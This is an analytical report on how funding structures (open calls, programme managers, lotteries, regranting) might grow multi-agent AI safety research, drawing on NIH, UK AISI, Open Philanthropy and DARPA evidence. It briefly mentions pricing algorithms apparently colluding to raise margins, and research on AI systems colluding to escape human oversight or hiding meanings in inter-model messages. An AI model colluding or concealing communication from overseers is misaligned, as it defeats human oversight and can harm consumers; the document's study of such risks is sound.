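# Which funding structures best grow a young technical safety field

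## Funding structures and what a young safety field needs

Governments, charities and companies pay for research whose outcome nobody can know in advance, and in universities they mostly do so through grants. In *Scientific Grant Funding*, a review of the economic research, Azoulay and Li (2022) define grants as upfront payments for research that no contract could fully describe. The funder cannot demand the money back if the research fails, as a lender would, and does not specify the product it expects, as a buyer would. With a prize, the funder names a target and pays whoever reaches it. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a better film-recommendation algorithm, and more than 2,000 teams submitted entries. Netflix could do this because it had a large dataset to share and a single error score for ranking entries, and young research fields rarely have either.

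A funding structure is the set of rules that determine who chooses the research topics and the recipients, what the money pays for, how long it lasts, and what happens after failure. Two grant programmes can therefore differ in almost everything that matters to a researcher.

The most familiar structure is the open call, a public invitation to submit proposals, which reviewers then rank. A programme manager is an expert with a budget and a fixed term who sets a technical goal, chooses teams and can stop or redirect them. The usual model is DARPA, the US defence research agency. A people-based grant funds a researcher for several years without a fixed project. In regranting, a funder gives individuals budgets to make grants on their own judgement, often small and fast ones. A partial lottery selects at random from the proposals that reviewers have judged good enough to fund. A focused research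 organization (FRO) is a temporary non-profit team with full-time staff that builds one tool, dataset or method for others to use.

| Structure | Who sets topics | Who selects | What the money pays for | How long | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Applicants, within the call's subject | Reviewers, then the funder's staff | A described project | Usually a few years | No repayment; renewal becomes unlikely |
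| Programme manager | The manager | The manager, with advice | Work towards a set technical goal | Fixed term with milestones | The manager redirects or stops the team |
| People-based grant | The researcher | A panel that judges the person | The researcher's time and laboratory | Several years | A lenient first review, in some schemes |
| Regranting | The regrantor and the recipient | One person, or a few | Almost anything, often a small start | Often a single payment | Rarely a formal consequence |
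| Partial lottery | Applicants | Reviewers set the threshold, chance does the rest | A described project | As in an open call | As in an open call |
| FRO | Founders and funder, at the start | The funder, who backs a team | Staff and equipment for one product | A planned end date | The team disbands or changes its plan |

Funders can choose the features in these bundles separately. A lottery changes only the last step of selection, so a funder could also use one to award people-based grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, lets scientists propose their own topics but also issues targeted requests for applications on subjects it thinks have been neglected because no single committee covers them.

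Azoulay and Li's rule of thumb is that a funder should choose research topics when it knows what output it wants and can specify it, and leave the choice to applicants when it lacks the information to find the promising areas. DARPA fits the first case fairly well because its parent, the Department of Defense, will often buy the result. A safety funder falls between the two cases because it can usually name the harm it wants to prevent but often has little idea which method would prevent it.

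In a new field, funders also can't easily tell whether an area with no research lacks money or good ideas. In 1958 the NIH set up a committee to review proposals in genetics, then an emerging subject. Besides ranking proposals, its members organized symposia and published volumes that set out the field's methods and standards. Within 20 years the number of applications had grown about tenfold. This is an encouraging precedent for funders who want to build a field deliberately, but genetics was advancing quickly anyway, and nobody knows how many of the applications would have come without the committee.

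### Multi-agent safety and its missing tests

Multi-agent safety is the study of harms that arise when many AI agents, often run by different parties, interact. An agent here is a system that pursues a goal with some independence, such as a program that sets prices or books travel. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures by the agents' goals and by how people want the agents to behave. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that leaves some of them worse off without making any better off, and the report's examples range from wars to overfished lakes. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but people wanted them to compete.

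Petrol prices in Germany are a documented case of apparent collusion between programs with different owners. From 2017, many stations adopted software that adjusts prices using past prices, information about competitors and the weather. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 working paper by Assad and co-authors, who found that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% across all markets with more than one. The evidence for collusion is indirect because the researchers observed margins, not an agreement. But programs can collude without an agreement, since each can learn from experience that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. Inspecting one station's software would probably have shown only a program that was good at making money for its owner.

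A small experiment in the same report illustrates this point more sharply. The researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the US convention of pulling to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on the Indian convention of pulling to the left. Each convention works well in its own country, but when the two models shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

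Developers nonetheless mostly test their systems in isolation, and the field has few agreed tests. One existing benchmark, GovSim (Piatti and colleagues, 2024), puts language models in charge of a shared fishing lake, a common pasture and a polluting industry. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing 54% of the time. But a benchmark becomes shared only when different groups use it to compare results, and realistic tests are hard to build because an agent's score depends on which other agents take part. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, from June 2026, puts testbeds (controlled environments for running agents repeatedly) first among four priorities. Three months later, in its *New Memo* on governance, the foundation was still asking for evaluations and sandboxes that test how agents behave with other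 systems.

The field's boundaries are unsettled. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives multi-agent risk its own category, yet one respondent described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". This affects which proposals a funder counts as on topic and who is competent to review them.

### What "quickly" and "well" would look like

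A funder can measure speed almost from the first day by counting the days from application to decision, the days from decision to payment, and the number of people who start work on the subject. Quality takes longer to show, and in a young field it seems to depend on a few things a funder can observe.

One measure of a funding structure is whether newcomers stay in the field. A researcher who takes a grant, writes a paper on interacting agents and returns to an earlier subject has added less to the field than someone still working on it three years later. This can be measured from employment histories. The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes a study by Elisabeth Ruth Perlman, Stephanie Cheng and co-authors that tracked the jobs of laboratory staff, many of them students and postdocs, when the NIH renewed a grant 30 or more days late. Older evidence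 comes from the grants that George Soros funded for more than 28,000 Soviet scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ganguli (2017), whose work Azoulay and Li review, found that the grants more than doubled publications at the margin and kept recipients in research.

Another measure is whether other groups pick up the methods, which can be tracked by counting the teams without ties to the builders that run the test or download the data. In biology, Furman and Stern (2011) found that centres that certify and distribute materials such as cell lines sometimes doubled the citations of the research behind those materials. Reproduction is a stricter standard, because an independent team must run the experiment again and get the same result. In multi-agent work, that requires access to the same agents and environment, which a company may withdraw when it retires a model.

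Freedom to publish unwelcome findings matters more in this field than in most, because companies that build agents also pay for some of the research on them. It can be assessed by checking whether a grant agreement lets the funder veto or delay publication, and by counting how often funded researchers publish results that embarrass a sponsor.

Any of these measures will change grantees' behaviour once they know about it. Azoulay and Li warn that counting publications encourages researchers to chase weak ones, and they cite Chinese policies to promote patents that seem to have produced patents on unimportant work. They recommend measuring several outcomes instead of one. That advice probably applies especially to head counts, the easiest figure for a fast-growing field to report.

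### Why winners and losers make a poor comparison

Even with good records on all of this, a funder would get the wrong answer by comparing people who got grants with people who did not.

In a hypothetical funding call, 100 researchers apply for 20 grants. Without a grant, the 40 strong researchers would each write 6 useful papers over the next three years, and the other 60 would each write 2. A grant adds exactly 1 paper for anyone who gets it. The reviewers are competent and give 16 of the 20 grants to strong researchers.

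- Average for winners: (16 × 7 + 4 × 3) / 20 = 6.2 papers
- Average for losers: (24 × 6 + 56 × 2) / 80 = 3.2 papers

The gap is 3 papers, and the grant caused 1 of them. The other 2 are the selection effect, the part of grantees' success that comes from who they were. Better reviewers make the comparison more misleading. If all 20 grants went to strong researchers, the gap would rise to 4 papers, but the grant would still add only 1. The funder wants to know the counterfactual, how the same people would have done without the money, but nobody can observe that directly.

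A matched comparison pairs each winner with an unsuccessful applicant who has similar training, past output and subject. In the example, it compares strong applicants with strong applicants (7 against 6) and the rest with the rest (3 against 2), and recovers the true effect of 1. This works as long as strong applicants can be identified from their records, which may not be the case. Li and Agha (2015) found that NIH reviewers' scores predict later output even after accounting for quantitative measures of the applicant, so reviewers evidently notice things that matching misses.

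A cut-off design deals with those hidden differences by comparing applicants who scored just above the funding line with those who scored just below it. Their scores are nearly equal, so the grant is the main difference between them. Howell (2017) used this approach on a US Department of Energy programme for small firms and found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. The result applies only to borderline applicants, and the method needs many of them. In a call with 100 applicants, taking the five on each side of the line gives a sample of only ten. The method also fails if staff often fund proposals out of rank order.

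A random draw balances both recorded and unrecorded differences between winners and losers, on average, and it does so across everyone in the draw. Suppose reviewers screen out the weak proposals and leave 40 applicants, 30 of them strong, for 20 grants. On average, the winners and losers each include 15 strong researchers and 5 others. The expected average outcome is 6.0 for winners and 5.0 for losers, and the difference of 1.0 is the effect of the grant. A single draw can still be misleading because, about one time in seven, the winners include 17 or more of the strong researchers, which widens the expected gap to 1.8 or more. Effects are harder to measure in real research than in this example because a few exceptional results carry most of the value, and detecting a change in something that rare takes a large trial.

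All of these methods measure a grant's effect on individual researchers, which can differ from its effect on the field. If two applicants have the same idea and the grant lets one of them publish first, that person's record improves a great deal, but the field gains perhaps a few months. Azoulay and Li suggest comparing whole research areas in such cases, for instance clinical trials in diabetes with those in similar diseases, but multi-agent safety has few obvious comparison fields.

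Funding structures are also hard to compare because the strength of the evidence varies between them. An open call produces a ranked list of rejected applicants, but a regrantor who approaches researchers directly does not, and FROs are too few and too different for matching to be very informative. A structure with weak evidence may still be a good one. Azoulay and Li note that funders seldom collect outcomes for the applicants they reject, which makes the problem worse.

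### Plenty of money, few people to judge proposals

AI safety as a whole is no longer a poor field. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main partner is the foundation Good Ventures, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which reports these totals, puts 2026 on track for more than $1 billion, with $352 million in August alone. Spending will lag behind these commitments because some of the largest grants run over two or three years. By comparison, the June 2026 call for multi-agent safety offers up to $10 million in total.

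Decisions have sped up too. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety. That is a showcase example, not an average, and it is far too early to know what the institute will produce.

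The funder says its main constraint is staff time. In a May 2026 recruitment post, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its staff estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and says that when a position stays empty, the money usually sits in an account for another year. The team had closed a standing request for proposals so that its staff could focus on finding founders for new organizations.

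Recruiters have an incentive to stress the shortage, and one commenter on the recruitment post, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, disputed it. The commenter could name five established organizations able to absorb an extra $10 million, and asked why a month or two of common-sense investigation was not enough. Coefficient Giving replied that some groups want a wider mix of funders, some uses of money fall below its bar, and others are waiting in a queue that nobody has time to work through. Creating new organizations also takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.

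Both sides may well be right about different parts of the field. Giving more to a group with a long record looks fairly easy. Multi-agent safety has few such groups, so a larger share of its money has to go to people and projects without a record, and few people can judge those well. An open call gets around this shortage by using outside reviewers, but in a field this small many of the people qualified to review a proposal will want to submit one themselves.

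## Open calls judged by reviewers: the NIH and recent AI safety calls

Most of the good evidence on open calls comes from the R01, the NIH's standard grant for projects that scientists propose, usually lasting three to five years. Economists have linked decades of reviewers' scores to the papers and patents that followed. No AI safety funder has a record that long, so the R01 provides the best evidence of how well reviewers choose projects, though its panels judge mature subjects with thousands of practitioners.

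### From application to funding line

The NIH first publishes an invitation, and most invitations leave the topic to the applicant, who writes a budget and a research plan of about a dozen pages. As Myers explains in the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, the agency then assigns each application to a panel and an institute. The panel, made up of specialists in one branch of science, such as bacterial pathogenesis, judges the application's quality. The institute, which is responsible for a group of diseases, as the National Cancer Institute is for cancers, supplies the money. The applications a proposal is scored against therefore differ from those it competes with for funding.

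Typically three panel members read an application closely and give it a preliminary score from 1, the best, to 9. The panel then usually drops the weaker half and meets to discuss the rest, which every member scores. The NIH averages these scores and converts the average into a percentile, which ranks the application against others the panel has recently seen. A percentile of 5 is excellent and 50 is middling. In the period the main studies cover, the NIH funded proposals in order of score until the year's budget ran out, as Boston University's *Does Peer Review Really Work?* describes. The funding line is the score at which the budget runs out.

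That line has become much harder to clear. In Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, Mike Lauer, who oversaw the NIH's external research funding from 2015 until 2025, discusses how the agency went from funding 60% of applications to 10%. The odds per person look better, probably because many scientists submit several applications. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a summary of agency figures, reports that the rate for established investigators fell from 27% to 20% in a year, and the rate for people within ten years of their degree fell from 26% to 19%. The number of R01 winners fell from 7,720 to 5,885.

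Reviewers have a harder job when one in ten proposals is funded, because they have to choose among strong ones. When the NIH funded more than half of the proposals it received, they mainly had to find the weak ones.

### Whether scores predict results

*Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) compared reviewers' scores for more than 130,000 R01 grants, which the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, with the publications, citations and patents that followed. With the applicant's publication and grant history, institution, career stage and degrees held constant, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The economist Lars Lefgren, who was not involved in the study, told Science News in *A peer-reviewed study finds value in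 peer-reviewed research* that reviewers do, on average, have some ability to judge proposals.

A year later Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion from the same data. They kept the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, since few others now win funding, and tested how well the percentile predicted which grants would earn more citations than the median. They measured this by the area under the curve, which is how often the percentile correctly ranks a random pair of grants, one from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half. The result was 54%, where chance would give 50% and perfect prediction 100%. The percentile accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how productive the grants were.

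Both results can be right because one concerns averages and the other concerns individual grants. Fang and colleagues also found that each percentile point of improvement in score went with about 9.6 more citations, or roughly 180 more per grant at the 1st percentile than at the 20th. But grants with the same score differed from one another far more than that. The slope and correlation they report imply a standard deviation of around 600 citations. An agency that makes thousands of awards will therefore do better on average by following the scores, but a panel can learn almost nothing from them about whether a proposal at the 8th percentile will turn out better than one at the 12th.

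Fang's team thinks review can still separate the top 20% of proposals from the bottom half, according to an account in The Hospitalist. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. A proposal in the bottom half normally got no money, so it produced no NIH-funded papers to count, and the few that staff funded anyway presumably had other strengths. Neither analysis can show what happened to the ideas the NIH turned down.

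Citations also come from the same community as the reviewers. If a panel shares its field's fashions, its scores will predict citations even where the fashions are wrong. Multi-agent safety has a more basic problem, which is that so few people work on it that a useful testbed might collect only a handful of citations in its first years.

A safety funder would probably do better to use reviewers' time to weed out poor proposals and to stop treating small differences among the top ones as real. Some funders go further and choose among the close cases by lottery.

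### How far reviewers agree

Poor prediction is less surprising given how little reviewers agree. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH review with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement about quality in either the ratings or the written critiques.

*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a presentation of the same research programme, reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Among individual reviewers, alpha was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, so reviewers mostly agreed with others on their own panel, while different panels agreed no more than chance would produce. A unanimous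 rejection by one panel is therefore weaker evidence against a proposal than it seems.

The experiment had one serious limitation. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* notes that the NIH eventually funded all the test applications, some at once and others after revision. Reviewers would have agreed more if some had been plainly bad. Another experiment avoided this problem by giving 412 scientists 48 R01 proposals, half of which the NIH had never funded. Agreement was still low. Three reviewers together gave a reliability of about 0.2 on a scale that runs to 1, and the researchers estimated that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

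Most funders cannot recruit twelve reviewers per proposal, especially in a young field. A call with 100 full proposals would need 1,200 reviews from people who understand the work and have not submitted proposals of their own. Reviewers would probably also agree less than they do in medicine. Biomedical reviewers share a rough idea of what a sound experiment looks like, but researchers who study interacting agents have not settled which simulations count as evidence about real agents.

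### What renewal does to risky work

Much of the worry about review panels is that they prefer safe projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, looked for this preference in R01 grant renewal decisions. Azoulay (2023), in a proposal for further research at the NIH, puts the sample at 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015.

They measured risk in four ways, all from the research that scientists actually did:

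- whether the work had extreme outcomes, at the far ends of the range
- whether it was disruptive, in the sense that it displaced earlier work instead of adding to it
- whether the scientist had pivoted away from previous research
- whether the work stood apart from what others in the field were doing

One study found that riskier grants were renewed at markedly lower rates on every measure of risk, even after adjusting for differences between investigators, institutions and grants. The penalty was larger for new investigators than for established ones.

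The result on pivoting matters most here, because a young field grows by persuading people to pivot. If a safety funder attracts a game theorist with an open call and then runs renewals the way the NIH does, it could lose that person just as the new work starts to produce results.

This evidence is limited because the data cover grants, not applications, so a grant may have lapsed because the scientist never applied for more money. Nobody has yet shown that panels penalize risk when they first choose a project. Azoulay proposes investigating this with the NIH's internal records and randomized trials of changes to review.

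One likely cause is that agencies typically rank proposals by their average score. *Choose Your Moments*, a study of how biomedical researchers choose between projects, points out that novel ideas seldom get high marks from everyone. On the NIH scale, where lower is better, a proposal with scores of 3, 3 and 3 averages 3.0 and beats one with 1, 1 and 8, which averages 3.3, even though two of three reviewers thought the second proposal outstanding. In the study's experiment, scientists' own choices differed systematically from a ranking by average score. A funder that wants unusual proposals could consider the spread of scores as well as the mean, at no extra cost.

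### The price of changing a scientist's subject

A call can only fund people who apply, and a young field needs many applicants to come from other fields. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, used the NIH's targeted requests for applications to estimate how much funding makes up for a given change of research direction. Applying is an easy decision for scientists whose earlier work is close to the subject, but those further away have to give something up. Myers compared who applied with how far they had to move from their earlier work and how much money they could expect, allowing for the competition they faced.

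Getting scientists to change direction was expensive. According to the abstract of the 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called this a qualitatively small change of direction. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, also describes the costs as high. Yet the draft found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal at current levels, so paying scientists to move was not a waste.

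At that price, the $10 million in the 2026 multi-agent call would get ten biomedical scientists to change direction slightly for one year. The figure probably overstates the cost for AI safety. A biologist who changes subject may have to replace equipment, staff and years of accumulated samples, while an economist or a computer scientist mostly needs time and access to models. But no one has made the same estimate for those fields, and their researchers have other reasons not to switch, such as a reputation with journals that may not publish the new work.

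The safer conclusion is that a call will get more for its money from people whose work is already close to the subject. For multi-agent safety, that means researchers in game theory, auction design, distributed computing and the study of cooperation. It helps if the call describes its problems in terms they already use. Doctoral students have less existing work to abandon, so they should also be cheaper to attract. The risk of recruiting only from nearby fields is that some applicants will add a paragraph about AI agents to the project they were going to do anyway, and reviewers who are new to the field may not notice.

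### What applying costs

Open calls also take up applicants' time. If 1,000 people apply for 60 awards and each spends 15 days on a full proposal, they spend 15,000 days in total. A funder can reduce this by asking for a short statement first and inviting only the better candidates to write a full proposal.

| Design | First stage | Full proposals | Total days | Days per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
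| One stage | None | 1,000 × 15 | 15,000 | 250 |
| Two stages | 1,000 × 1 | 150 × 14 | 3,100 | 52 |

With one stage, applicants together spend 250 working days per award, about a year of one person's work. Two stages cut that by four-fifths. They also reduce the reviewers' work, from 3,000 careful reviews to 450 if three people read each full proposal. The drawback is that the funder rejects 850 people based on one day's writing, and the evidence on reviewer agreement gives little reason to trust that judgement in close cases.

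Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom treated a funding call as a contest and argued in *PLOS Biology* in 2019 that this kind of waste is inherent in the system. In its account of their argument, the University of Washington (2019), where Bergstrom works, cites an estimate that science professors spend up to a fifth of their research time on grant applications.

In a simple model, twenty equally good applicants compete for one award worth 200 days of research to the winner, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort put into proposals. Each applicant keeps working until an extra day on the proposal adds less than a day of expected benefit, which with these numbers happens at 9.5 days. Together they spend 190 days to win an award worth 200. If they all agreed to halve their effort, each would still have a one-in-twenty chance and the group would save 95 days. But any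 applicant could gain by breaking the agreement, so it would not last.

Gross and Bergstrom use a richer model, in which applicants' ideas differ in quality and the funder learns something about that quality from the proposals. They still conclude that, when a funder can support only a few proposals, the effort researchers waste may be comparable to the scientific value of the funded research.

That conclusion rests on a model, not on measured losses, and one of the model's assumptions may not hold for people new to a field. In *Burning Money*, an earlier abstract of the argument, Bergstrom and Gross assume that preparing a proposal has, to a first approximation, no value beyond helping the funder choose. This may be about right for an established biologist writing a fifth application that year. But if a mathematician who has never thought about AI safety spends two weeks working out what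 could be done, that work might be the most useful thing the call produces, whether or not the proposal is funded.

Applicants cannot hold each other to an agreement to spend less time on proposals, but a strict word limit partly achieves the same result, since spending three weeks polishing 300 words gives an applicant little advantage. Both of the large AI safety calls of 2025 opened with a short first stage.

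### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. Alignment research aims to make AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from the AI developer OpenAI.

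UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out how the institute planned to choose projects. Applicants had six weeks to submit an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. AISI judged these submissions on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted applicant then spent four weeks developing a full proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert AISI assigned to help. A separate panel assessed the proposals, so sponsors did not judge work they had helped to shape. Each funder in the coalition could score applications by its own criteria.

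The planned timetable put decisions between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks after the 10 September deadline. UK AISI's *Grants* page gives similar times for the institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which promised a shortlist in two to four weeks and a decision within four weeks of a full proposal.

Most of the selection happened at the first stage, which about one applicant in eight passed. About six in ten of the shortlisted proposals then won funding. So roughly 700 of the 740 or so rejections were based on about 1,200 words per application, and the timetable allowed one week to read them all. Only the other 41 rejections came after the four weeks with a sponsor and the expert panel.

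The two-stage process saved applicants time. Together they spent about 37 days per award, under the assumptions in the table above and with one day for the first stage and 14 for the second. They would have spent 200 if all 800 had written full proposals. If the expression of interest took three days, which seems more realistic for a form of that length, the figure would still be only about 64. But the programme's quality depends heavily on a fast reading of short texts, and no study has tested how good such readings are in this field.

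The call seems to have reached beyond the usual applicants. AISI says the projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Two of the three it describes in detail come from people known for work in other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules and information to AI systems, which is a short move in Myers's sense because they have spent much of their careers on that theory. Eva Silverstein, a Stanford physicist, is working with Surya Ganguli on making the training of AI models more predictable. The third project comes from LawZero, which was already in the field, since the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit to build safer systems.

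The list of disciplines doesn't show how many lead researchers were new to AI safety, though, because an economist may have worked on it for years and a computer scientist may be new to it. AISI could find out by checking how many of them had published on alignment before they applied, and whether they are still doing so in 2029. The unsuccessful applicants would make a useful comparison group, particularly the 41 who reached the second stage.

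AISI's payment terms are poorly suited to building a field. It pays most grants monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on milestones, and the guidance allows payment in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can easily wait for its money, but a new non-profit with no reserves may struggle to make payroll.

The other is about continuity. When AISI announced the awards, it said applications for a second round would open in the summer. The programme's later web page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to run other academic grants. The page also says over £27 million went to more than 60 projects, whereas the announcement gave £27 million as the money available. If all of it went to about 60 projects, the average was around £450,000. More than 700 people had an alignment project in mind and might have improved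 it after a rejection, but they now have no second round to aim for.

The call did well on speed. In a few months it drew proposals from hundreds of institutions and produced a portfolio that AISI's staff could hardly have found by asking around. It is too early to judge the research, and there is no evidence yet on whether the newcomers will stay.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025) ran an open call for technical AI safety research in the first half of 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first submitted a 300-word statement. The funder aimed to respond within two weeks and to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. Its own staff chose the grants, without a panel of outside reviewers.

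Open Philanthropy also kept much more control over topics than the NIH does with an ordinary R01. Its call listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and warned that proposals in three others would face a high bar, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems and conceptual work on the risks. Open Philanthropy said the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not an objective ranking. This is a sensible policy for a small team, because people choose badly in subjects they do not understand, but it also limits the field to what the evaluators know.

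Interaction between AI systems had a modest place among the favoured areas. One area covered tests of whether AI systems could collude to escape human oversight, and another covered hidden meanings in messages that models pass to one another. No area was devoted to markets, negotiations or accidents among agents with different owners. A researcher with a good project on pricing software could still have applied, but would have had to guess how the staff would receive it.

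Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was, and it did learn that. In a late 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, Coefficient Giving reported "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year and said it would like to reopen the call, perhaps permanently. But the team had only three grantmakers and had to "aggressively triage" the promising proposals it received. It expected to make more than $130 million in grants in 2025, up from $40 million in 2024, although this includes many grants made outside the call.

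Such a call can bring in new people indirectly, through an established group. Good Ventures lists a $1.1 million grant to Redwood Research, an established AI safety group, to work with outside researchers on projects related to the call. Redwood could supervise these researchers, which the funder's three grantmakers had no time to do. It would be useful to know whether the researchers went on to do their own safety work.

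Coefficient Giving has also closed its AI governance call and has not decided when to open another. When a funder's staff do all the judging, their work grows in proportion to the number of applications, and they spend most of it on the majority they reject.

### AI as applicant and as reviewer

Language models could make this worse by making proposals easier to write but no easier to review. There are signs of this at the NIH. In a July 2025 notice, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, the agency limited each lead researcher to six applications a year after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. But a single extreme case doesn't establish a trend. More people applied for R01 grants in 2025, but a shortage of money elsewhere could explain that just as well as language models. There is even less evidence that AI is increasing applications to safety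 calls, since 800 applications to a new £27 million fund is not a surprising number.

There is better evidence that AI affects who wins. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) describes research in which reviewers tended to favour abstracts written with AI help. Qian, one of the researchers, suggests that reviewers may reward incremental, feasible projects that promise several papers, and that language models help applicants fit that template. This is conjecture, but it matches the penalty for risk that Azoulay and Greenblatt found in renewals. If correct, it would also weaken the contest argument's one defence of long proposals, which is that careful writing is a sign of a careful scientist.

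*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could do some of the reviewing. It compared models' choices between 92 pairs of AI safety proposals with experts' labels. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

The best model matched the experts' labels on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Guessing would match about 46, and chance moves that number by about 5 in either direction. The model's lead over guessing is therefore suggestive at most, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky result more likely. Even people who know the subject would choose differently from the experts in nearly a quarter of pairs, which fits what the NIH experiments found.

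Newer models have not closed the gap. Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test on three of them in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and two scored near chance and one below it. Models of that generation solve hard problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Nobody can check a research proposal that way, and a field without shared tests gives a model few examples of good judgement to learn from. A funder could use models for clerical work, such as finding duplicates, checking budgets or spotting applications that are plainly off topic, but the few people who know the field would still have to choose between serious proposals.

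## Programme managers who build shared tests: DARPA's speech and language research

When a field has no common standard for its results, funders depend on the judgement of a few experts. Speech recognition was in this position in the early 1980s, and American funders had mostly lost patience with it. Programme managers at DARPA restored funding by building a test and paying research teams to compete on it. Multi-agent safety also has few shared tests, which makes speech recognition one of its closest precedents.

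### Money without a measure

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI funding based on archives and 45 interviews, describes DARPA's earlier approach. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the agency's early computing work, believed in funding people rather than projects, and in 1963 he gave MIT $2.2 million. DARPA then made grants of $2 million to $3 million a year, with few conditions, to a few leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The same researchers helped DARPA plan what to fund next.

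DARPA's managers had no good way to tell how the work was going. Koch and Peterson quote a DARPA-commissioned history that describes a "code of silence" among grantees, who avoided embarrassing each other in front of the manager. The manager judged progress partly by how nervous the speakers looked. Large budgets and wide discretion, which these managers had, were evidently not enough.

Speech recognition and machine translation lost their funding much earlier than the rest of AI. In 1966 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation for the National Academies. Three years later he attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal, comparing its appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline" and accusing its promoters of relying on deceit and glamour. His criticism largely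 ended funders' interest in computational work on language until 1986, apart from one more attempt between 1972 and 1975.

Charles Wayne, a programme manager who had moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency, restarted the funding and made evaluation central to it. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, the language researcher Kenneth Church (2017) says that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time, and calls the emphasis on evaluation "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Koch and Peterson credit the idea to another DARPA manager, Allen Sears, who had only a small budget in 1985 and proposed contests to measure the return on it immediately.

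Wayne organized the first contest in 1987, with two entries. Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on rules, and the engineering firm BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings which sequences of sounds and words are likely. BBN's model won, but by so little that it might have been luck. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won clearly. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, said linguists had dismissed the approach as "dumb engineering".

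### How a common task works

Mark Liberman, a linguist who once headed that field at Bell Labs, describes the method in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*. A common task consists of a formal measure of performance and a shared body of training data, and researchers compete openly to compare approaches. In practice, a round goes roughly like this:

1. The manager picks a task that is narrow enough to score and useful to the sponsor, such as transcribing recorded speech.
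2. The funder pays for a dataset, in this case recordings with correct transcripts. Teams get one part to train their systems, and the organizers keep the rest hidden so that nobody can win by memorizing the answers.
3. The organizers fix a scoring rule before the contest.
4. Each team runs its system on the hidden recordings, and a neutral body scores the output. DARPA relied on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.
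5. The teams explain their methods to each other, the funder decides whom to pay next, and the cycle starts again with new or harder material.

Under Sears's plan the winner got the grant, but every team had to share its methods.

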